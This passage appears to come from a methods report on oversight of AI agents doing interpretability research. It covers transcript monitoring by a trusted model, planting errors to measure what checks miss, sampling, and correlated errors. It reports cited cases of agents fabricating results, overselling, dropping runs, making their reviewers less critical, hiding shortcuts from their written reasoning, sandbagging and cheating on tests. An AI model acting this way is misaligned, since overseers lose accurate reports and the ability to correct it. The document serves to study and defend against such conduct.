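The trusted model compares the transcript with the report and with the plan the team stored at the start. Four kinds of mismatch matter most in interpretability work.

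| Mismatch | How it might look in the sarcasm study | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped run | The log contains a test on a second set of sentences, but the report doesn't | The run used the wrong layer by mistake |
| Measure changed after the results | The plan names accuracy on new sentences, but the report gives accuracy on the original ones | The new sentences turned out to be duplicates |
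| Claim without an experiment | The report describes the effect of disabling the head, but no tool call disabled it | The agent was describing a published result |
| Recalled answer presented as a discovery | The agent names the exact head before running anything | The team's prompt mentioned the head |

None of these proves that the agent misled anyone, since honest exploration also produces abandoned runs. The trusted model has to decide whether the report is misleading. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce counts a report as overselling only if it would mislead a reasonable user and the agent could easily have given an accurate account. By this standard, the agent can leave out a run that used the wrong layer, but it must report the failure on the second set of sentences.

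An ordinary program can do some of the work of comparing the report with the log. It can list every logged run that the report never cites and search for calls that disabled the head, which would expose reported ablations that never took place, like those Tan found. The trusted model then judges whether an omission changes the conclusion.

The trusted model's instructions should be specific. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. AI reviewers there were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them which kind to look for. When agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that made the reviews less critical. Misleading write-ups occasionally convinced even reviewers that were looking for the right kind of cheating. A team should therefore write the instructions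 itself, name the four mismatches in them, and have the trusted model read the log before the report.

### Actions, results and written reasoning

The tool calls are the most reliable part of the transcript, provided that a separate program keeps the log. If the log contains no request to disable an attention head, the agent did not disable it with those tools. The log is equally reliable as a record of what the tools returned, but the trusted model still has to read the code that produced those results to check that an "ablation" actually disabled something.

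Comparing an agent's claims with its tool results can expose fabrication. In one session that Transluce examined, a coding agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, and every reply came back empty. The agent made up a specific decision for each question and saved the list as the user's choices. An interpretability agent could similarly invent numbers for its report when a patching function returns nothing, and a weak model could notice that the numbers have no source.

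The written reasoning is different because the backbone produces it, and there is no separate record to compare it with. It is still very useful. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had a language model read the reasoning of o3-mini, a frontier model in early 2025, to catch it exploiting flaws in how coding tasks were scored. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only the agent's actions and outputs. The monitor could also be weaker than o3-mini, which is encouraging for a team whose trusted model is weaker than the backbone.

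But written reasoning is better evidence against an agent than for it. If the agent writes that the second set of sentences "ruins the story" and then leaves it out, the team knows why the run is missing. The team can't conclude that an omission was innocent just because the agent wrote nothing about it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that a model's written reasoning can't be taken as a full account of how it reached an answer.

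The trusted model should also check any excuse it finds in the reasoning. If the agent writes that it dropped the second set of sentences because of a formatting error, the trusted model can look for the error, since the log contains the sentences. The Redwood Research account describes agents that skipped parts of a task and called them future work or a known limitation. AI reviewers often accepted such excuses, and it was hard to tell whether the agents believed their own excuses.

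### How often coding agents oversell

The largest counts of overselling come from software development, where thousands of people have shared their sessions with coding agents. Transluce studied about 8,600 sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from its own staff. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. When it called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best argument for the opposite verdict, then decided whether to uphold the original.

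| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A case was severe if it had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live, or if the agent's conduct was blatant. Inventing the user's sixteen decisions was severe. In a milder case, an agent listed a link on a web page as "verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. It had written the link and deployed the code successfully, so the claim was probably true. The equivalent in interpretability might be testing a head on English sentences and reporting that it works in every language.

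The figure of about 2 percent for severe overselling applies only to SWE-chat, and across both collections it is closer to 1 percent. Differences in users, tasks and models could all contribute to the gap, and Transluce warns against comparing models for the same reason. The judge found overselling in 34.5 percent of sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.4 percent with Opus 4.7, but there were only 46 Opus 4.7 sessions and they involved different work.

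These rates may be too low for the kind of omission that matters most in research. Transluce found it harder to catch agents "lying by omission" than to catch false statements, because the judge had to check the entire transcript for something that wasn't there. A dropped run is easier to find than an obvious test the agent never ran, because only the dropped run leaves an entry in the log.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, and counts an episode only if the developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes counted, 22.58 percent involved inaccurate self-reporting, usually a premature claim of success. That figure is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with Transluce's share of sessions. It also leaves out every false report that the developer believed.

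Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. The growth is uncertain, however, because Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in either code-editor or command-line sessions when they analysed the two groups separately. Inaccurate self-reporting made up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (26.66 percent against 20.36), and these sessions were concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix may explain part of the trend.

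Overselling was common in both studies, but they are not fully independent, because 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used also came from SWE-chat.

### How interpretability research differs

A developer often discovers a coding agent's false report within minutes. In many of the episodes that Tang and colleagues describe, the agent announced that a feature worked and the developer's next message reported that it didn't. Among the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49 percent needed the developer to push back, and the agent corrected itself in only 2.99 percent. Nothing crashes when an interpretability agent gives an attention head the wrong label, so the mistake may never prompt an objection.

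Interpretability agents may also oversell more often. According to the Redwood Research account, the problem was worst on tasks that were large or difficult, that weren't ordinary software engineering, or whose results a program couldn't easily check. Much interpretability research meets all of these conditions. The account rests mainly on one researcher's experience with two older models, which he used for unusually hard tasks. He thought there was about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, but that something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

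Transluce often couldn't see the full codebase, so it couldn't judge how much a skipped test mattered. But if an interpretability agent can reach the target model only through a program that logs every request, the transcript contains all the experiments behind a finding. The trusted model can then check the numerical claims more completely than Transluce's judge could.

Rates from coding don't apply directly to interpretability, where "severe" would have to mean something else, such as a false finding that leads a team to approve a dangerous model. The 2 percent figure is still a reasonable starting point for estimating how much checking an alarm would need.

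### How many alarms are real

Let b be the share of transcripts that are bad, c the share of bad transcripts that the trusted model catches, and a the share of good ones that it flags by mistake. Then

real share of alarms = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·a)

Suppose 2 percent of transcripts are bad, and the trusted model flags 90 percent of the bad ones and 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 transcripts, it flags 18 of the 20 bad ones and 49 of the 980 good ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged transcripts, or about 27 percent, are bad.

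The next table keeps the 90 percent fixed and changes the other two rates.

| Bad transcripts | Good transcripts flagged | Real alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 2% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 35% | 5% | 315 | 33 | 91% |

The first row roughly matches severe overselling in Transluce's own sessions, and the last row roughly matches any overselling in SWE-chat. The same trusted model could therefore seem excellent at finding ordinary overselling but nearly useless at finding severe cases in a well-behaved group of agents.

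An alarm that is right 27 percent of the time is still worth having. A reviewer reads 67 transcripts instead of 1,000 and finds 18 of the 20 bad ones. The other two are among the 933 transcripts without an alarm, so 0.2 percent of those are bad. But reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing alarms quickly, including the real ones.

Long transcripts make a low false-alarm rate hard to reach. If the trusted model checks 100 claims in each transcript and its errors are independent, it can wrongly object to only about one claim in 2,000 before it flags more than 5 percent of good transcripts (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent).

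Tang and colleagues found that a second review can reject many of the episodes flagged in the first. Their first pass with GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 episodes, although they had instructed the model to be precise and use direct quotations. A second pass with the same model kept 53.9 percent of them. Two experts then checked 200 of the episodes it kept and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

The rejected episodes had two common faults. In some, GPT-5.4 had flagged behaviour as poor practice although it hadn't bothered the developer. In others, it had faulted the agent for something when the log lacked the files or tool calls needed to assess it. A model reading interpretability transcripts could make both mistakes, for example by treating every abandoned run as suspicious or by reporting that an experiment was missing when it had only been left out of a shortened transcript. The team should give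 the model the complete log and require it to cite the entry behind each objection.

Having a second model review the alarms also loses some real cases. Suppose the second model clears 80 percent of the false alarms in the example above and keeps 90 percent of the real ones. That leaves about 16 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 62 percent are real. But the two models together catch 81 percent of the bad transcripts, down from 90 percent. If both models tend to make the same mistakes, the second will clear fewer of the false alarms.

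All of this assumes that the trusted model sees every transcript and that the 90 percent detection rate is right. In 2026, outside testing found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own agents. The detection rate is also unknown for an agent trying to look innocent, because the coding studies could count only cases that their judges or developers noticed.

### Why written reasoning may become less informative

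Training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 percent more frequent. Anyone who judged the model by counting those words would have wrongly concluded that it was improving.

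A trusted model that relied on the reasoning alone would miss many more shortcuts at the second rate than at the first. If 20 transcripts contained one shortcut each, about two would go unmentioned at the first rate and seven at the second.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

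*CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding a model for reasoning that passed the monitor made it more capable and better behaved, as long as the training pressure was light. A team that trains its own interpretability agent would be tempted to train it to set off fewer alarms in the transcript checks. Choosing the backbone or prompt that sets off the fewest alarms applies a milder version of the same pressure, because it favours agents that write less about their shortcuts as well as agents that take fewer.

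Reasoning can also become less informative without any penalty, because more capable models need to write less of it down. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models can also control what they write unusually well. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the backbones that HyVE's developers tested, still scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any model current in October 2026. The benchmark did not exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so nobody knew this at the time.

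In response, Anthropic's interpretability team is working on ways to monitor a model's activations directly. Most teams could not use such methods on the model their agent runs on, because they access it through a company's servers and never see its activations. The remaining teams would depend on tools like the ones that failed to improve predictions in CHIVE, although detecting that a model is hiding something may be easier than explaining why it made a particular mistake.

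Losing the written reasoning would weaken some checks much more than others. Even an agent that reasons silently has to send a request to the program that runs the experiments before it can patch an attention head. The log would therefore still reveal dropped runs and claims without an experiment, as well as a changed measure if the team had stored the plan. A recalled answer might leave no trace, just as Claude never mentioned recognising the indirect-object task while working on it.

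## Planting errors to measure what the checks miss

If a trusted model flags 18 of 20 bad transcripts in real work, the team sees only the 18 and doesn't know that the model missed two. To estimate how many errors its checks miss, the team can plant some of its own and count how many the checks find.

### Testing against an opponent

A control evaluation tests safeguards by having one team play a misbehaving model while another runs the checks. For an interpretability agent, the first team would write false findings, and the second would receive them mixed with real ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for AI safety research. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and the other tries to find them with help from agents. The test would produce a catalogue of the errors that escape, how serious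 they are, and how well different review methods work.

Testing only against ordinary mistakes isn't enough, because an agent that is trying to mislead can choose which mistakes to make. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of wrong labels and 20 percent of overgeneral claims. It would catch 55 percent of the errors from a careless agent that makes equal numbers of both, but only 20 percent from a misleading agent that makes only overgeneral claims. Protection against deliberate errors should therefore be judged by the lowest catch rate for any type of error, rather than by the average used for honest errors.

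Real checkers can be much better at catching some kinds of error than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Their own reviewing system caught 71 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, but only 47 percent of those that misrepresented a cited paper.

A control evaluation is only as demanding as the team that plays the model. If that team runs out of ideas early, the checks will look better than they are.

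### Estimating how many errors remain

Error seeding, or planting known errors to measure how many a check misses, began as a way to keep people alert. Operators of SAGE, an American air-defence system, watched radar screens on which little happened, and planted signals kept them attentive. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg described a similar system that would secretly insert errors into programmers' code. According to *Software Quality*, in 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM turned the idea into a way to estimate the number of faults in a program.

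The estimate is

real errors in total ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose a team plants 20 false findings among an agent's own findings, and the checks catch 15 of them, or 75 percent. The checks also catch 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, those 30 are about 75 percent of all the real errors, so there were about 40 and about 10 remain.

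Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, with an exact binomial 95 percent interval of about 51 to 91 percent. Dividing the 30 real errors found by each limit gives a total of 33 to 59, so 3 to 29 could remain. If the team had planted 100 errors and caught 75, the interval would be about 65 to 83 percent, which gives a total of 36 to 46 real errors.

The team has to confirm the 30 real errors before it uses them in the formula, because checks also raise false alarms. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured both rates for a checker built on GPT-5. They planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had helped to write, and the checker caught 60 percent. In 60 other papers, people confirmed 263 of its 316 objections, or 83.2 percent. The checker had flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers. Correcting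 for both rates gives

4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

Bianchi and colleagues don't make this calculation, and say only that their count is probably conservative.

Planted errors are themselves a hazard if nobody finds them. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 of an estimated 300 original ones. That leaves about 81 original faults in the program, along with 27 planted ones. A team that plants false findings should keep a list of them and withdraw every one before anybody relies on the results.

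### Scoring a catch

The test set needs sound findings as well as planted errors, because a check that rejects everything will catch every planted error. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve language models a correct and a faulty version of each of 114 hardware designs, one version at a time. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8 percent of the faulty versions but rejected 58.8 percent of the correct ones. The simplest source of sound findings is the original of each altered finding, which the team can give to a fresh run of the checker.

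The checker should also have to name the planted error. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 percent of the faulty designs in Mahmud's test but gave the right reason for only 41 percent. If a checker rejects a false finding about an attention head because of how the code is formatted, the team shouldn't count that as catching the error.

### Choosing errors for interpretability

It is easiest to start from a finding the team has already verified and change one thing.

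| Planted error | Example | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The report says that head 9.9 copies the giver's name | Patch the head and see which name becomes less likely |
| Mismatched controls | The report labels a feature for informal French "technology and troubleshooting", and compares its texts with recipes and match reports | Try English posts about computer problems |
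| Overgeneral claim | The agent tested a head on English sentences, and the report says that it works in every language | Try other languages |
| Omission | The report leaves out that a score covers only the first 20 examples | Compare the report with the code and the log |

The surrounding files have to match the altered claim. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, planted errors in answers from a system that turns questions into database queries. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new result. An interpretability team should likewise run the comparison with the badly chosen controls and report the number it produces. If the team edits only the report, a checker can notice that the report doesn't match the log and still miss the problem with the controls.

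The planted finding also has to be false. In six of Mahmud's original 120 pairs, the supposedly faulty design worked correctly and had failed its test because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the faults the models had apparently missed. The risk of planting an error that isn't one is greater with interpretability labels. The disputed "previous-token head" label in Pythia-160M would be a poor planted error, because a checker could reasonably accept it.

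Overgeneral labels are easy to make in bulk. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* made them by doubling the set of inputs that a correct label covers, using random inputs as the additions. A good score should fall as a result. The correlation between label and activity fell for 99.9 percent of neurons when it was calculated over all inputs. It fell for only 60 percent when half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random, which is how OpenAI sampled texts for its GPT-2 explanations. Replacing the random additions with a real broader category gave almost the same results.

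Balanced accuracy detected the overgeneral labels only 54 percent of the time because it barely changes when a label for a rare feature is too broad. If a feature responds to one input in 1,000, a label twice as broad wrongly covers about one more input in 1,000, so the share of other inputs it correctly rejects falls from 100 to 99.9 percent. Balanced accuracy therefore falls by only 0.0005, whereas precision falls from 1 to 0.5. Sparse-autoencoder features are often this rare, so a team that scores labels on random text could miss most of its planted overgeneral labels, a problem that closely matched controls avoid.

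The planted errors should include omissions, because these seem to be the hardest errors to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt was far too easy for the models, and making the errors harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The best system then caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. For one of these, Litvak removed a statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that this information was missing.

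Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of four types at three levels of severity. To keep the number realistic, they put at most four in any copy of a paper. They also had the systems review a clean copy. Nearly all the capable systems caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The three strongest systems caught 57 to 73 percent of the subtle errors.

An interpretability team should also report a separate catch rate for each type of error, because the overall rate depends on how common each type is in the planted set. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of wrong labels and 47 percent of overgeneral claims. If the planted set has equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 63.5 percent. But if nine in ten of the agent's real errors are overgeneral claims and the rest are wrong labels, the check catches about 50 percent of the real errors.

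### Why planted errors are easier to catch

Mahmud compared planted and real errors in the same 42 hardware designs. Language models made the real errors when trying to write the code, and the planted ones were small automatic changes to correct code, such as a swapped operator. The twelve reviewing models missed the planted error in 9 of 504 reviews (1.8 percent) and the real one in 28 of 504 (5.6 percent). Mahmud suggests that planted errors are easier to spot because each is a single wrong symbol, whereas a model's own mistake is part of code written to look right.

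The gap was much larger in Venkat and Anjali's study. Their system withholds answers that score badly on a set of checks. It withheld 426 of 480 answers with planted errors, or 89 percent, but only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. Half of the planted errors were of kinds that a fixed rule could detect, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist, and the model rarely made that mistake on its own. Another model judged which of the model's own answers were wrong, so the 43.7 percent is less certain than the 89 percent. The system also withheld 35.7 percent of the correct answers, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones in normal use.

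A gap of that size would make the estimate of remaining errors far too low. If a check catches 30 real errors and 89 percent of planted ones, the formula gives a total of 34 real errors, of which 4 remain. If the check really catches only 43.7 percent of real errors, there were 69, and 39 remain.

Some real errors are hard to catch because they look plausible. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes an artificial scientific literature with seven classes of error planted in its data. Several layers of checks together caught 81 percent of the errors, and most of those they missed were plausible values. Comparing reports of the same material caught 58 percent, but it was useless for materials with only one or two reports. A new interpretability finding has the same problem, because nobody else has published on the same head or feature.

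Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for research by AI agents. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that remain are the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. If so, errors that people invent will poorly imitate an agent's real ones.

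The team can plant real errors from the agent's earlier work, which are more realistic than invented ones. But these are probably easier to catch than the errors that escaped, because the team has them only because somebody caught them. The best candidates are errors that only a long and unusually careful investigation uncovered. Even with these, it's safer to treat the catch rate on planted errors as an upper limit for real ones, and the estimate of remaining errors as a lower limit.

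### Checking a random sample

Random sampling measures the error rate without planted errors. The team draws some findings at random and checks each one as thoroughly as it can. If a share p of all findings is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no wrong ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 60 and p = 5 percent, this is about 4.6 percent. If the team checks 60 findings and none is wrong, it can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. The general shortcut is the rule of three:

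upper limit ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons for interpreting reports of operations without complications, provided n is above 30. One wrong finding among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7 percent.

The rule assumes that the check never misses an error. If it catches only 60 percent, as Bianchi and colleagues' checker did, the 60 checks are equivalent to 60 × 0.6 = 36 perfect ones, and the limit is 3/36, or 8.3 percent. That 60 percent was measured on planted errors, and the checker may catch fewer real ones, which would raise the limit. At a catch rate of 40 percent, the limit would be 12.5 percent.

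Careful checking is slow. Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check an interpretability project. At that rate, checking 60 findings takes 132 hours, or more than three working weeks. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 300 clean checks (660 hours) if the method catches every error, or 500 (1,100 hours) if it catches 60 percent of errors.

Teams can save some of this work by pooling results. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several of these limits gives a more pessimistic answer than intended. If three samples of 60 are all clean, each has a limit of 5 percent. If they come from the same agent doing the same kind of work, the team can treat them as one sample of 180, with a limit of 1.7 percent.

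The sample has to be random. Auditors of company accounts follow a similar rule. For example, the Australian standard from the AUASB requires that every item have a chance of selection. With an untrusted agent, the team should also draw the sample only after the agent has submitted all its findings, so that the agent can't know which ones people will check.

A low error rate doesn't rule out a serious error. If one of 200 findings is false, a random sample of 60 has only a 30 percent chance of including it.

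### Dividing the budget

The *Thematic review* of audit sampling by the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, lists three ways to choose what to test: examine everything, select specific items, or take a sample. A team without time to check all its findings can combine the last two by checking each one that an important decision depends on, plus a random sample of the rest.

Suppose an agent submits 200 findings and the team has 132 hours, enough for 60 checks. The limits below apply if no finding in the random sample turns out to be wrong.

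| Important findings checked | Random sample from the rest | Limit on the rest, perfect check | Limit on the rest, check catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 200 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 40 of 180 | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 40 | 20 of 160 | 15% | 25% |

The rule of three slightly overstates the limit for a sample as small as 20 or a pool as small as 200. The middle row is a reasonable choice if about 20 findings could change whether a model goes into use. Checking all of them takes 44 hours and raises the limit on the rest by 2.5 points. With a purely random sample, the team would check only about six of those 20.

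People should decide which findings are important, because an untrusted agent could present a crucial claim as a minor detail. The random sample gives some protection if they overlook an important finding.

The two groups need separate estimates. Suppose the team finds 4 errors among the 20 important findings and 2 among the 40 random ones. Assuming a perfect check, the estimate for all 200 is

4 + 180 × (2/40) = 13 wrong findings

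Treating all 60 as one sample would give 6/60, or 10 percent, and an estimate of 20 wrong findings. This estimate would be too high because the important findings had more errors than the rest and made up a third of the checks.

The hours people spend checking planted errors come out of the same budget. Checking 20 at 2.2 hours each takes 44 hours, a third of the total. An automated checker such as MechEvalAgent is much faster, usually needing under 30 minutes for an agent's project. A team can therefore run such a checker on all 200 findings and 100 planted errors, measure how often it catches each type of error, and move some human hours to the types it catches least often.

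The human reviewers need testing too, since even an expert missed that the circuit score covered only 20 examples. The team could replace ten of the 40 random checks with planted errors. One round would give only a rough estimate, because catching six of ten is compatible with any catch rate from 26 to 88 percent. Ten rounds would give 100 results and a more precise estimate. Reviewers who know that some findings are false also have a reason to stay alert.

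## Small errors spread over findings that cannot be checked

A team can test a claim about attention head 9.9 by patching the head, but it has no such test for the conclusion that a model is safe to use. That conclusion rests on many findings and on a judgement about what they mean together, so it can be badly wrong even if no single finding contains a serious mistake.

Diffuse failure is harm that comes from many small errors, none of which matters much alone. It differs from a single disastrous act, such as an agent secretly changing the weights of a model it was supposed to study. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists "diffuse sandbagging" and "targeted sabotage" of safety research as separate routes to harm. (Sandbagging means deliberately working below one's ability.)

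A team has to prevent disastrous acts before they happen, so missing even one may be unacceptable. It can tolerate missing some small errors if it can measure the average quality of the work and correct the agent when quality drops, which requires someone who can tell good work from bad.

### A thousand labels and one judgement

Suppose an agent labels 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features in a new model. The team picks out the features whose labels mention deception and checks how often they activate in a large set of test conversations. They almost never do, so the team concludes that the model doesn't mislead its users. In fact, 20 of the 1,000 features are active when the model is misleading someone.

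If 10 percent of the labels are wrong and the errors fall at random, about 2 of those 20 features have the wrong label, and the team still watches the other 18. If the error rate rises to 13 percent and the errors are still random, 30 more labels are wrong, but on average they hide only 0.6 more of the important features. If the 30 extra wrong labels instead include those of all 18 features the team was watching, now labeled "politeness" or "customer service", for example, the error rate is still 13 percent, but the team watches none of the features it needs.

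A reviewer might accept any one of those labels, because a model that misleads a customer may well be polite while doing so. The agent also might not be hiding anything, because a backbone that tends to interpret ambiguous features charitably could produce the same list.

The team could try to notice the rise from 10 to 13 percent by checking a random sample. If it already knows that 10 percent is normal, the number of labels it has to check is

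n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.10 and p₁ is 0.13. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise. The answer is about 840 labels, or 140 hours of work at ten minutes each. About 460 would be enough if the team cared only about this batch of 1,000, since it would then have checked almost half of the labels in question. But if it also has to estimate the normal rate, from another agent's labels, it needs about 1,770 from each agent.

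The direction of the errors can reveal a problem much sooner. Some wrong labels make the target model look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous. Suppose the team checks 200 labels and finds 20 errors, of which 15 make the model look safer. If errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 15 or more on that side would be

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 2.1 percent

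The chance doubles to about 4 percent if the team would have been just as concerned by 15 errors on the other side. The team should have someone classify each error without knowing the running count, to avoid seeing a pattern because it expects one.

This test can miss a real bias. If three quarters of the agent's errors make the model look safer, a set of 20 errors will contain 15 or more of that kind only 62 percent of the time. Honest errors may also be skewed. If 60 percent of them normally make a model look safer, a set of 20 will contain 15 or more of that kind about 13 percent of the time, so that result wouldn't be surprising.

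The team could find out what is normal by having a trusted model label the same features, but the two models may lean the same way. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known outcomes. On average, all three gave "yes" too high a probability. Their signed errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the 0.77 must come from the questions, because a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Even so, agreement between a trusted model and the agent would be weak evidence that the labels are unbiased.

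### How honest agents could produce a misleading safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and argue that these agents could still lead researchers to approve a dangerous model. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of agents, alongside human researchers, to study the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer starts using the new model, which then helps to assess its successor.

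Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and experts may disagree about the result. Proving a theorem, by contrast, is a crisp task, because experts reliably agree on whether the answer is right. People can still supervise some fuzzy tasks well, such as identifying buses in photographs, because they can recognise a bus without being able to define one precisely.

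A safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. One is deciding what the available evidence measures. Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe by giving it a real chance to, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests, models with planted behaviours and probes. Someone then has to judge how far those results apply to the model in real use. The other is combining many results whose errors may be related.

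An agent that learns from human judgements of work that cannot be checked will also learn the mistakes in those judgements, and reviewers who share the same blind spots will then approve its errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already do plenty of bad work on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

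Human researchers also make mistakes that whole fields accept. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. That delay did little harm, but if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

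Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find than those of human researchers. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to interpretability.

| Reason | Possible effect on a set of findings |
|---|---|
| Training rewards human approval | The labels that are still wrong are the ones reviewers find convincing |
| Agents make unfamiliar mistakes | The wording of a test prompt reveals to the target model that an AI wrote it, which no human reader would notice |
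| Agents share weights and training data | Every agent on the project misreads the same ambiguous features |
| Agents produce far more research | Nobody notices that 200 findings all depend on one autoencoder |
| Some arguments may be beyond human understanding | An agent defends a label with a concept that no reviewer can follow |

Their paper presents an argument and reports no experiments of its own. The last reason is the most speculative because it concerns future systems far more capable than people. Shared training is the easiest to test because researchers can measure how often models make the same mistakes.

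### When ten findings count as two

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and they could all be wrong if that theory is wrong. Ten interpretability findings from one sparse autoencoder have the same weakness. If there is a 10 percent chance that the autoencoder has no features for deception, no number of further findings from it will remove that chance.

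A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much is lost. Suppose N findings each measure the same thing with an error of variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/N) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With n independent findings it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent findings that the set is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

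For ten findings with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. For a hundred, it is 1.98, and it never exceeds 2 however many findings there are.

Whether errors are independent matters when a team turns evidence into a probability. Suppose the team starts with even odds that a model is safe, and each finding is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Ten independent findings would give odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, leaving a 0.002 percent chance that the model is unsafe. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the odds are only 3^1.82, or about 7.4 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 12 percent. A team that treated these correlated findings as independent would overstate the odds of safety by a factor of thousands, even if each finding were sound on its own.

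Measured correlations between models are fairly close to 0.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average correlation of 0.39 among its nine judges, which made them worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. By the same formula, simulated groups of ten human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

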